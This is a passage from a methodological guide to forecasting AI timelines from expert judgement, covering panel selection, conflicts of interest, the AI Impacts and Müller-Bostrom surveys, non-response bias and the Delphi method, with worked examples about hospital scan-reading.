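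Asking people to rate their own expertise is easy, but it favors the confident and discourages people who know how little anyone can foresee. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to rate their expertise from 0 to 9. The average was 6.26 for technical work in AI and 5.85 for the survey's questions, which included when human-level machines would arrive. Few respondents can have had any feedback that would justify the second average. A few factual questions will show whether people who rate themselves highly know more, and the answers can also help set how much weight each person's forecast gets.

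Measured accuracy is the only one of the five criteria that directly tests forecasting skill. It selects superforecasters, people with proven records in forecasting tournaments, and leaves out specialists who have never entered one. Those records mostly cover short-term questions about politics and economics, so a sponsor should ask how many of a candidate's scored forecasts were about AI and how far ahead they were made.

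A good forecasting record isn't enough to settle who counts as an expert on future AI, because forecasters with good records can disagree widely. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, according to 80,000 Hours. A year later Samotsvety, a group with excellent records and a stronger interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts may explain part of the gap, but the groups also differed in how much they knew about AI and how important they already thought it was.

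Each method of choosing experts has a different fault, so a sponsor can use several and record how it chose each person. If people chosen for their publications and people chosen for their forecasting records give different dates, the sponsor knows that the choice of method affects the forecast and can publish both sets of dates.

### Should company staff be on the panel?

Employees of AI companies see systems months before the public does. 80,000 Hours is wary of forecasts by these companies' leaders, but still counts them among the people who have been most right about recent progress. It thinks they are too optimistic and expects AI to arrive later than they predict, but perhaps by only a few years.

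The obvious objection to counting AI company staff as experts is that they have a financial stake in early dates. But they might give early dates even if none of them owned shares, because people who expect AI to transform the world within five years are more likely to join an AI company than people who expect it to take fifty. A form that discloses shareholdings will not reveal this second effect.

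Staff at AI companies also influence the events they forecast. A company can bring a milestone forward by spending more on it, and a confident forecast may attract the money. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them. His forecasts were accurate, but a hospital couldn't have used them to estimate how many cases would occur without him.

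Inside knowledge helps more with short-term forecasts than with long-term ones. Company staff who have already used next spring's model have a large advantage in forecasting next summer's test scores but only a small one in forecasting 2045, and their financial stake is the same in both cases. It therefore makes sense to give them more places on a panel forecasting one year ahead than on one forecasting twenty years ahead. The sponsor can also ask them for facts separately from their forecast dates, such as what an unreleased system can already do, though confidentiality agreements will often prevent them from answering.

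People outside AI companies have interests too. Charities that work on the dangers of AI find it easier to raise money when the danger seems close, and a professor may have spent thirty years on a method that the new systems have made obsolete. If only company staff have to declare their interests, users will wrongly assume that everyone else is neutral.

### Four groups, one questionnaire

Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013, so their survey is a useful test of how much the choice of experts matters. They defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This is a lower bar than in the later AI Impacts surveys, which require the machine to be able to do every task.

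| Group | Answered | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| Two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2050 |
| The hundred most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 |

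People from the conferences on general intelligence made up a fifth of those invited but 42% of those who replied. Their median date was the same as the overall median, while the medians of the other three groups were eight to ten years later. Averaging the four medians, which counts each group equally, would have given 2047. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups came from, and they thought people in those groups were more willing to reply because they knew the senders.

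The ten-year difference may be partly due to chance, because opinions within every group varied widely. The mean dates of the general-intelligence group and the most cited authors were almost identical (2073 and 2072). The difference is also smaller than the 17-year gap that AI Impacts later produced by asking for a year instead of a probability.

The groups differed more about what would follow HLMI. The general-intelligence group gave a median probability of 90% that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of HLMI, while the most cited authors gave 50%. The average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome for humanity was 24% in the first group and 8% in the second.

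People who refuse to answer can bias a survey too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the first conference, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three answered. The two from the most cited group gave earlier dates than their colleagues, so Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that sceptics had not replied, though three answers are weak evidence against it. The published medians also omit everyone who answered "never", which makes little difference at the 50% mark but removes 28 of the 170 answers at the 90% mark.

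Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 expert predictions of human-level AI with 33 from non-experts and reported that both groups placed it about equally far away. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from researchers on general intelligence fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. These data are sparse and messier than those in the larger collection discussed above, but in both collections the people working directly on general intelligence expected human-level AI soonest.

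### Two samples from 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed the attendees. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. The median year by which respondents gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran only from 2031 to 2036.

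The meeting's survey is good evidence of what influential people in AI safety believe, and so of what they are probably planning for, but weak evidence of what AI experts in general believe. As one commenter pointed out, people who expect AGI to be far away have less reason to make a career of AI safety. Another complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and estimated that this group represented perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field. An organiser accepted that the meeting selected people concerned about AI risks, but said that the survey had found a wide range of views.

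The narrow spread of the summit's dates is not reassuring, because people who read each other's work and attend the same meetings will agree more however the question is defined. Answers varied more widely in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where the middle half of the answers about full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120, by one commenter's reading of a graph. The summit's clearer definition may also have reduced the disagreement, as another commenter thought, since "more than 90%" is easier to picture than "all".

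The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed a very different group. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses from April to June 2026, mainly from CFR members and people at foreign-policy institutes abroad. Of those who gave their details, 84% were in North America and 41% were 65 or older. Some 73% rated their knowledge of international relations at four or five out of five, but only 39% rated their knowledge of AI that highly.

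One question in the CFR survey asked whether two or three actors or dozens would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, but none asked when AI would reach any capability. Overall, 46% of respondents expected a few actors and 54% expected many, and the split depended heavily on age. Of respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected a few, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those 65 and over. If half the sample had come from the youngest of these bands, three-tenths from the middle one and a fifth from the oldest, with opinion within each band unchanged, a majority of 53% would have expected a few.

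Brandt and Segal say they wanted expert expectations, not a representative sample, which is a fair aim. The survey is most useful on matters its respondents know well. For example, they think a deal between the US and China is the most likely route to a binding agreement on AI. But most of them are well-informed outsiders on whether the cost of building advanced AI will fall, a question that may explain the split.

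Users should also ask who paid for a survey. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) covers 111 national security professionals and reports that most of them expect AGI-like systems within a few years. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project and was a partner in it. This doesn't make the finding wrong, but it is a reason to ask how the organisers chose the 111 participants.

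### Composing a panel of thirty

Suppose a health ministry wants to know when AI will be able to report most hospital scans without a radiologist's check. The organisers divide 30 places among six groups. To show why the division matters, the last column gives an invented answer for each group, assuming all its members agree.

| Group | Places | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI company staff, including makers of scan-reading software | 5 | 2029 |
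| University AI researchers | 6 | 2032 |
| Forecasters with scored records | 6 | 2034 |
| Economists and historians of technology | 3 | 2037 |
| Hospital managers and regulators | 4 | 2040 |
| Radiologists and radiographers | 6 | 2043 |

The median of the 30 answers is 2034, since the 15th and 16th answers are both 2034. Changing who takes part can move the median even if nobody changes their mind. If four radiologists and all four managers and regulators decline, and the organisers fill the eight places with company staff, who are keen to take part, the median moves to 2032. If four company employees and four university researchers decline instead, and radiologists take their places, it moves to 2040.

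The organisers also allow, across all the groups, no more than two people from any one employer and no more than ten who would gain financially from an early date. They set no quotas for opinions, because choosing ten early, ten middling and ten late forecasters would fix the panel's median before anyone answered. But they make sure that the candidates in each group include its best-known dissenters, a test that one commenter proposed for the AI safety summit.

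One reason to include six radiologists is that their profession would dismiss a forecast made without them. Another is that they know which parts of the job a test on old images leaves out.

Everyone who accepts fills in the same disclosure form:

1. Who has employed you or paid you for advice in the past three years?
2. Do you or your household hold shares or options in companies that make or sell AI? Choose a band: none, under £10,000, £10,000 to £100,000, or more.
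3. Would you or your employer gain or lose if people came to expect an early date? What about a late one?
4. What have you said in public about when this will happen?
5. Have you used unreleased AI systems in the past six months, and does any agreement stop you from explaining your reasons?
6. Where can we see forecasts of yours that events have already settled?
7. Who suggested you to us?

People who hold shares can still make forecasts, but anyone who will later help decide whether the milestone has arrived cannot. The organisers publish the totals for each group, along with separate medians for people with a financial stake and for everyone else. With so few people, a gap of a year or two between those medians means little, but a gap of ten years would be worth reporting to the minister.

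Before sending invitations, the organisers list at least three candidates for each place, using at least two of the five selection methods, and put each group's list in random order. They invite people in that order. If someone declines, or has not replied two weeks after a second reminder, they invite the next person on that group's list, unless that would break one of the limits. People who decline may not name their replacements, since they would tend to pick friends who agree with them. If a list runs out, the place stays empty.

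The organisers also ask everyone who declines what year they would have given. They ask when replying to the refusal, while the person is still answering emails, because Müller and Bostrom's later appeal drew so few responses. If the median is 2045 among those who declined and 2034 among the panel, the ministry should see both figures before it decides how many radiologists to train.

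## Running a one-time survey of AI researchers

A one-time survey can reach far more experts than a panel of thirty, but each expert spends only a few minutes on it. The longest-running survey series on AI is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round is a good guide to the procedure because the organisers published almost every step.

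### From a list of papers to a curve

The organisers first needed a sampling frame, the list of people a survey draws its respondents from. They included everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Grace and colleagues report that this produced about 21,800 names and 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked.

The organisers then tested whether payment would raise the response rate. They offered $50, or an equivalent gift to charity, to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. They sent most invitations on 15 October 2023, followed up with four reminders, and closed the survey on 24 October. The emails described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's opinions would have less influence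 on whether they took part.

In all, 2,778 people responded, or 15% of the working addresses. The rate would be 13% as a share of all the names the organisers first collected, and 14% if they counted only people who reached the last question. Reminders make a large difference. In 2022, the response rate was 8% or 9% before the reminders and about 17% after them.

The organisers estimated that respondents took a median of about 16 minutes. To keep the survey that short, they gave each person a random selection of the questions. For example, the survey covered 39 tasks, but each respondent estimated dates for only four, which gave around 250 estimates per task. Because the selection was random, each smaller group still represents all the respondents. But analysts can't compare a person's answers to two questions if nobody received both. Questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI)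 and full automation of labor went to separate groups, so nobody knows whether any individual would have put them decades apart.

For each milestone, respondents gave three points on a probability curve, with either the years or the probabilities fixed in advance. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls.

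Asking for three points also helps show when someone has misunderstood the question. Someone who gives 50%, 30% and 20% for the next 10, 20 and 40 years has probably divided 100% among three periods. The question asks for the chance *by* each date, which cannot fall as the dates get later. The organisers dropped 555 answers from 206 people for this reason. Counting incomplete and otherwise unusable answers, they removed nearly 8% of the 17,793 collected. They kept answers of "never" and entered them as 100 million years.

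### The 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds

| Round | Authors invited | Respondents | Response rate | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML, two machine learning conferences | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | A random half of those at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Everyone at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and in the journal JMLR | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 |

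The 50% date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Surveying a wider group of researchers in 2023 does not seem to explain the jump, because that year's respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave much the same answers as the full sample.

Dates for narrower tasks moved much less. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents gave earlier dates for 21 of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds and later dates for the other 11, and the average change was one year earlier. Compared with 2016, the 2023 respondents gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks, even though they brought HLMI forward by fourteen years. Researchers may have changed their minds mainly about the last and hardest part of the work. Or a general sense that AI was speeding up may have influenced their answers about HLMI but not about tasks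 such as folding laundry or winning at poker. The survey data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

A second difficulty with comparing rounds is that different people answer each time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a partial remedy. In 2019 the team surveyed 524 machine learning researchers and also recontacted participants from 2016. This second group's combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but so few had replied that the change could easily have been chance. A sponsor who wants to know whether experts are changing their minds needs to plan for this in the first round, by asking permission to contact participants again and recruiting enough of them to allow for dropouts.

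In the early 1970s, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long computing would take to reach adult human intelligence. Most answers ranged from twenty years to more than fifty. The people who said twenty were wrong, but Michie didn't ask for probabilities, so we can't tell whether they thought that forecast was nearly certain or only slightly more likely than not.

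### The 2024 round and its late release

AI Impacts sent out the fourth round in December 2024 and released the report in September 2026. The report's title summarizes its findings: *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,778 respondents in its own previous round. A University College London survey had also reached 4,260 in the summer of 2024, according to Tech Brew (2025).

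The first version of the 2023 results, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), came out about three months after the survey closed. The 2024 results took 21 months. A forum user asked for newer surveys in AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), and Grace replied in July 2025 that they should be out soon. They were still unpublished three months later.

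Because of the delay, the survey had lost most of its value as a guide to current opinion by the time it was published in September 2026. Researchers had moved their HLMI date by thirteen years in the fourteen months before October 2023, so their views may have changed again after December 2024. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. More recent expert dates were already available from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose panel had answered in April and May 2026.

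Other uses of the survey were less affected. The answers still record what researchers thought in December 2024, so they add a data point to the series, and some of the forecasts could already be scored when they were published.

The University College London survey had a milder form of the same problem. When its first results appeared in spring 2025, Tech Brew warned readers that the responses predated reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

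A sponsor can guard against this by writing a release date for the main tables into the contract, perhaps eight weeks after the survey closes, and letting the full paper follow. Grace wrote that the 2023 results came out long before their journal version because "AI survey results are much more interesting sooner than later".

### Testing for non-response bias

In 2023, 85% of the people with working addresses did not take part in the survey. If their views differ from those of respondents, the results have non-response bias, which a large sample doesn't fix. Suppose 60% of respondents expect HLMI before 2050. At a 15% response rate, the share of everyone invited who expect this could be anywhere from 9%, if no nonrespondents agree, to 94%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is plausible, but only evidence about the nonrespondents can narrow the range.

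The organisers drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and used public information to compare their gender, region, career stage, citations and type of employer. The largest difference was that people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people from Asia were 84% as likely.

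A difference like this biases the dates only if the underrepresented group gives different dates. Most of these characteristics had no statistically significant link with respondents' answers about HLMI. The main exception was region. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they made up 39% of those who dated HLMI and gave their region. At 84% of the average response rate, they would have been about 46% of the people invited. Correcting for this seven-point gap would make the combined date earlier by roughly 0.07 × 11 years, or less than ten months.

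The comparison can't detect a difference of opinion between people whose recorded characteristics match. Suppose two professors are the same age, work in the same country and have equally many citations, but one responds because she finds forecasts of HLMI interesting and the other doesn't because he thinks they are nonsense. The organisers' test would treat them as a match. The organisers also rely on the dates that industry respondents gave to judge the effect of losing so many of their colleagues, who may not have responded because they knew about unreleased systems and couldn't discuss them.

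The organisers also asked respondents how much they had thought about the subject before. Only 7.6% had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the survey. But the answers don't show how many sceptics refused to take part.

Grace has suggested a better test: pay some people much more than $50 and see how the answers change. An organiser could pick 100 non-respondents at random and offer them $300 each. If 60 accept and their dates resemble the original respondents', the sponsor has much less reason to worry about non-response bias. If their median is fifteen years later, the survey missed people with different views, which a comparison of citation counts would not have shown.

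None of these tests covers people outside the sampling frame. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Even if every author replied, the survey would miss doubters who never went into machine learning.

### The criticisms and Grace's replies

The 2023 results drew heavy criticism, much of it about the finding that the median respondent saw a 5% chance of AI causing an outcome as bad as human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the headlines that followed. The criticisms of method apply equally to the forecast dates. Grace answered many of these criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025.

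A 15% response rate is normal for a large survey, but the results can still be biased if the people who reply differ from those who don't. A reader raised this problem in a comment on Grace's illustrated summary, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), arguing that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks and so may never have opened the survey. Grace replied that the survey's 15% response rate was typical or better for its size. In one analysis of 199 surveys, the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for lists of more than 20,000 people was around 10%. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a large University College London study, had a response rate of 4%.

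Grace's stronger evidence is that hardly any people left the 2023 survey when they reached the questions about extinction. Of the 3,270 who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything, having seen at most three pages. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. The evidence is weaker for the 2022 survey, which 73% finished.

Grace also looked at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They gave the same median risk of 5%, so people with a long-standing interest in the danger cannot have produced that figure. This is good evidence against the charge that worried researchers dominated the survey, but weaker evidence against the reader's point about unconcerned people who never opened it.

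**Respondents had little time.** The 2,752 people whose milestone answers went through the organisers' checks were asked about roughly six and a half milestones each. Even if they had spent all 16 minutes on these, they would have had about two and a half minutes per milestone to give three points on a curve, and they also had to answer questions about risks and social effects. That is too little time to work through the cost of computing, the limits of training data and the history of robotics, so respondents had to rely on views they already held, and few had thought much about the subject. Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough estimates, and would often prefer more dedicated analysis to acting on the exact numbers.

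**The answers contradict each other.** *AI Impacts Survey*, by the blogger thezvi, has a section headed "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". Grace puts this first among the survey's real weaknesses, though the organisers publish the differences between wordings. Grace adds that predictions vary so much that respondents must be fairly inaccurate on average, although their combined judgement might still be good. That hope is reasonable if their errors point in different directions, because averaging partly cancels them. But if the form of a question pushes nearly everyone towards later dates, the average will be later too, however many people answer.

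**Respondents have no practice at forecasting.** Grace and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the answers as one piece of the puzzle. Grace defends the survey by arguing that governments have to guess anyway. A minister who decides to rush or regulate a technology is already acting on a guess about what it will do, and the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated one. This is a good reason to run the survey, but it doesn't help a sponsor decide how much weight to put on the 2047 forecast.

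Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funded the 2023 survey, also pay for work on the dangers of AI. Grace says that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so the organisers have little incentive to please funders. Users can check the survey for bias because the organisers registered their analysis plan in advance and published the questions and the anonymised answers.

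### When a survey is the right choice

Surveys cost little per respondent. Grace puts the 2023 rewards at about $100,000, or $36 per respondent, not counting staff time. Suppose the health ministry wants to know when researchers who build scan-reading software expect it to work without a radiologist's check. It could invite 2,000 researchers who have recently published on medical imaging, expect about 300 replies at a 15% response rate, and pay out at most $15,000.

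With 300 replies, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Quadrupling the sample would halve that margin but cost another $45,000 in rewards. The ministry would do better to spend the money on following up with a random group of non-respondents, because a larger sample would not reduce the bias from who chooses to reply.

That survey would show how widely the researchers disagree and whether those in industry expect earlier dates than those in universities. A panel of thirty is too small to settle either question. If the ministry repeated the survey every year with the same wording and the same kind of sampling frame, it could see whether opinion was moving before it committed each year's training places. It would have to keep the wording even if it found a better one, because any change would break the series. The AI Impacts surveys even kept tasks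 from 2016 that AI might already have mastered.

A survey is a poor choice when the ministry needs to know why the experts disagree. If half the researchers say 2030 and half say 2045, those who say 2045 may know that software fails on images from unfamiliar scanners, a fact about AI that the others might accept if they heard it. Or they may be thinking of how long regulators take, which the question told them to ignore. Respondents can't tell which reason explains the later dates if they never see each other's reasoning, and neither can an organiser who has only the dates.

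## Running a Delphi study

Unlike a one-time survey, a Delphi study lets experts see each other's reasons. If the organisers pass on the worry about unfamiliar scanners without naming anyone and ask everybody to answer again, some of the researchers who said 2030 may choose later dates. Others may explain why they expect developers to fix the problem sooner.

### RAND and the four features

Researchers at RAND designed Delphi in the 1950s. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer used it to estimate how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Nobody had data on such an attack, and in an ordinary committee junior members might have deferred to senior ones.

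Rowe and Wright's 2001 review, *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, lists four features that define a Delphi: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical group answer. Panellists don't know who gave which answer, so they have to judge a famous professor's date by the reasons given for it. Repeated rounds let them change their minds privately. The organisers control the feedback by summarising everyone's answers, including those of people who would have stayed quiet in a meeting. The group answer is usually the median of the last round, so the panel never has to negotiate a date, and the answers of people who disagree still count.

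The Delphi method was meant to reduce social pressure, but it doesn't remove it. A panellist who learns that nearly everyone else said 2030 may move their own forecast towards that year without having heard any argument for it.

The best-known early Delphi study made forecasts up to fifty years ahead. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes its six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one of the four questionnaires. Just over half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. The others included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

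In the first round, the organisers asked the science panel to name inventions that the world needed and could achieve within fifty years. They turned the replies into 49 items. In the second round, panellists spread their probabilities for each item over a series of periods. From these, the organisers worked out the year by which each panellist thought the chance reached 50%. In the third round, they announced the items on which most panellists agreed, asked those who disagreed for their reasons, and reworded some of the remaining items. In the fourth, they showed the panel the majority's date and the minority's reasons, and asked again.

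The median forecast for one item, on drugs that change personality, moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Meanwhile, the organisers changed the item's wording from "popular use" to a fuller description of which drugs and what purpose. Gordon and Helmer could not tell how much the wording, the arguments and changes in who replied each contributed to the 67-year shift.

Time's *The Futurists* (1966) described Delphi as questioning experts repeatedly until they nearly agreed. That became the popular idea of the method, and it makes agreement sound like the goal. Gordon and Helmer had been more careful, and did not claim that their panels' predictions were reliable.

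### What the 1964 panel expected of machines

An early list for the automation panel included computers becoming the most significant intelligence on Earth. Since people could read that in many ways, the organisers replaced it with a machine comprehending standard IQ tests and scoring above 150. In the last round they added that "comprehends" meant only the ability to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams.

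The first median for the IQ version was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. Before the last round, the panel saw a minority's argument that the machine would arrive within 20 years because researchers would by then have solved problems such as general pattern recognition. The final median was 1990, and the middle half ran from 1984 to 2000.

No machine could read and answer such a test in 1990 or 2000. Language models started doing well on the verbal parts in the early 2020s, so the median was more than thirty years too early. The wider range from the previous round had reached the 2020s, but the range moved away from the right answer as the panel converged.

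The forecast would still have been wrong if the panelists had been asked for the year by which they were 90% sure the event would happen. Across several panels, that year was typically about 1.8 times as far away as the year people gave for a 50% chance. With the 50% year 26 years away, the 90% year would have been about 47 years away, or around 2011.

The narrower range also doesn't show that 19 people reached a common view by exchanging arguments, because few people answered every round. The automation panel returned 10, 10, 15 and 19 questionnaires in its four rounds. Only 15% of the 26 participants, or four people, answered all four, and eleven answered just one.

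Gordon and Helmer also published a chart that orders 25 automation developments by median date. They give exact medians for only a few, so the medians of the others in this table lie between two known dates.

| Development | Panel's median | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up legal information by computer | 1974 to 1979 | Lawyers could do this from 1973 |
| Direct links from shops to banks to check credit | 1974 to 1979 | Electronic card checks spread in the 1970s and 1980s |
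| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974 to 1979 | Usually grammatical only from the late 2010s |
| Office automation displacing 25% of the workforce | 1974 to 1979 | Nothing on this scale in the 1970s |
| Widespread robot services, including housework | 1979 to 1990 | Robot vacuum cleaners from the 2000s, but general household robots are still rare |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Not before the 2020s |
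| Newspapers sent electronically and printed at home | 1990 to 2010 | Online newspapers from the mid-1990s |
| Brain-computer link that extends intelligence | 2010 | Implants help some paralysed people use computers, but don't make anyone cleverer |

The panel did well at forecasting when records would be stored and sent by wire, but its dates for advances in language, reasoning and robots were decades too early. Eight items are too few to show that experts generally expect AI too soon, and researchers in the 2020s have mostly underestimated its progress.

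### Running the rounds

A health ministry that wanted a Delphi on AI and hospital scans could run it like this:

1. **Write the question and recruit the panel.** The question needs resolution criteria, as in any forecast. Rowe and Wright suggest between 5 and 20 people with different specialities. Experimenters who compared groups of 3 to 11 found no clear effect of size.
2. **Pilot the questionnaire.** Four or five people who won't be on the panel answer it, then explain in their own words what they thought each question meant. If two of them describe different events, the organisers rewrite the question and try it on someone new.
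3. **Run the first round.** Panellists work alone. They give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and a few sentences of reasoning. If the organisers don't yet know what to ask about, they start with an open round, as the science panel did in 1964.
4. **Send the feedback.** Everyone gets the median, the quartiles and all the reasons, without names. The organisers correct misunderstandings of the question but leave the arguments alone.
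5. **Run the second round.** Panellists answer again, and anyone who changes a date says what prompted the change.
6. **Apply a stopping rule.** The organisers set it before they see any answers. They might stop after three rounds, or after two if the median has moved by less than a year and no more than one panellist in ten has moved by more than two years.
7. **Publish every round.** The report gives the first and last distributions, the number of people who left, and the reasons of those who still disagree.

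It is easy to put too little work into the pilot. Gordon and Helmer had help testing their first questionnaires, and still thought afterwards that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous.

Panellists' reasons matter more than the statistics. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some panellists the others' reasons, gave some only the averages, and asked the rest to answer again without feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their changes tended to improve accuracy. The other two groups made bigger changes, which did not tend to improve accuracy.

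In a classic Delphi, only panellists whose forecasts fall outside the interquartile range have to explain them. Asking everyone is better, because two panellists can both say 2032 for incompatible reasons. One may expect rapid progress and slow testing while the other expects the reverse, and a median of 2032 would not show that they disagree.

A Delphi study should stop when the panellists' answers are stable, even if they still disagree. If four panellists settle on 2030 and three on 2045, and each side has read the other's case, another round would mostly tire them. The ministry needs to know that the panel is split and why. Gordon and Helmer accepted some of the criticism that they had favoured the middle of the panel. They wished they had pressed harder for the minority's reasons and let others criticise those reasons, even if that took an extra round.

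The number of rounds to run is partly a guess. In one experiment, the quality of the answers improved until the fourth round, and in another, accuracy peaked at the third and then fell. Rowe and Wright settled on three. Panelists also drop out with each extra round. If a fifth of them leave after every round, a panel of 20 shrinks to 16 in the second round and about 13 in the third, so a sponsor who wants 12 people in the third round would need to start with at least 19.

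Rounds should follow each other quickly. The 1964 rounds were about two months apart, long enough for circumstances to change. Panellists on war prevention gave lower chances of a major war in January 1964 than in June 1963, even among those who answered both times. A new AI model can come out between rounds, so the form should ask whether panellists changed their forecasts because of someone's argument or because of something that happened in the meantime.

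### Seven experts, two rounds

Suppose seven experts forecast when AI will be able to report most hospital scans without a radiologist's check. In the first round they answer 2027, 2028, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2045 and 2070. The median is the fourth answer, 2032. The quartiles are the second and sixth, 2028 and 2045, so the interquartile range is 17 years.

The expert who said 2027 writes that software already does well on chest X-rays. The one who said 2045 writes that rare diseases provide too few images to test on, and the one who said 2070 doubts that any hospital will accept the legal liability. The organisers pass these reasons on to all the experts and remind them that the question is about what AI can do, not what hospitals will permit.

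The second-round answers are 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2034, 2040 and 2065.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 2028 | 2029 |
| Median | 2032 | 2031 |
| Upper quartile | 2045 | 2040 |
| Range between quartiles | 17 years | 11 years |

The range has shrunk to about 65% of its original width, close to the five-eighths typical of the repeated questions in 1964. A minister could easily take this to mean that the forecast has improved.

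If the capability arrives in 2030, the second round made the median slightly more accurate, moving it from two years off to one. But if the capability arrives in 2045, the median went from 13 years off to 14. The first range extended to 2045, while the second stops at 2040. Assuming that the experts kept their order, the one person who was exactly right in the first round also moved to 2040. The answers and the convergence are identical in both cases, so the minister can't use the convergence to tell which case applies.

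The experts' reasons are slightly more helpful. The expert who moved from 2045 to 2040 may have learned of a new collection of images of rare diseases, or may just have felt uncomfortable differing from the others. A new collection would be a reason to trust the new date, and the organisers can check that it exists. The expert who said 2070 moved by only five years after the reminder about liability, which is odd, so the organisers should ask whether that person has a second objection or is still answering a different question.

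Dropout can make forecasts converge without anybody changing their mind. Suppose the experts who said 2045 and 2070 leave, and the other five repeat their first answers. The median falls from 2032 to 2030, and the range between the quartiles shrinks from 17 years to six. The organisers should therefore calculate the change between rounds only for people who answered both, and report the last forecasts of those who left.

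The panelists who drop out of a Delphi study may well be those who disagree with the majority. A study of home communication services in 1972 found that people who dropped out were considerably more critical of the project than those who stayed.

### Does Delphi make forecasts more accurate?

In Rowe and Wright's count of experiments, Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one. Their summary also reports one tie and one study whose result depended on the task, though their main text lists two ties. Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of judgments from people who had not interacted in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two.

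The comparison with averages is more useful to a sponsor, because a sponsor could get an average from a single survey. Many of the experimenters compared a panel's last round with its first. This is a fair test because the same people answer the same questions, and only the feedback comes in between.

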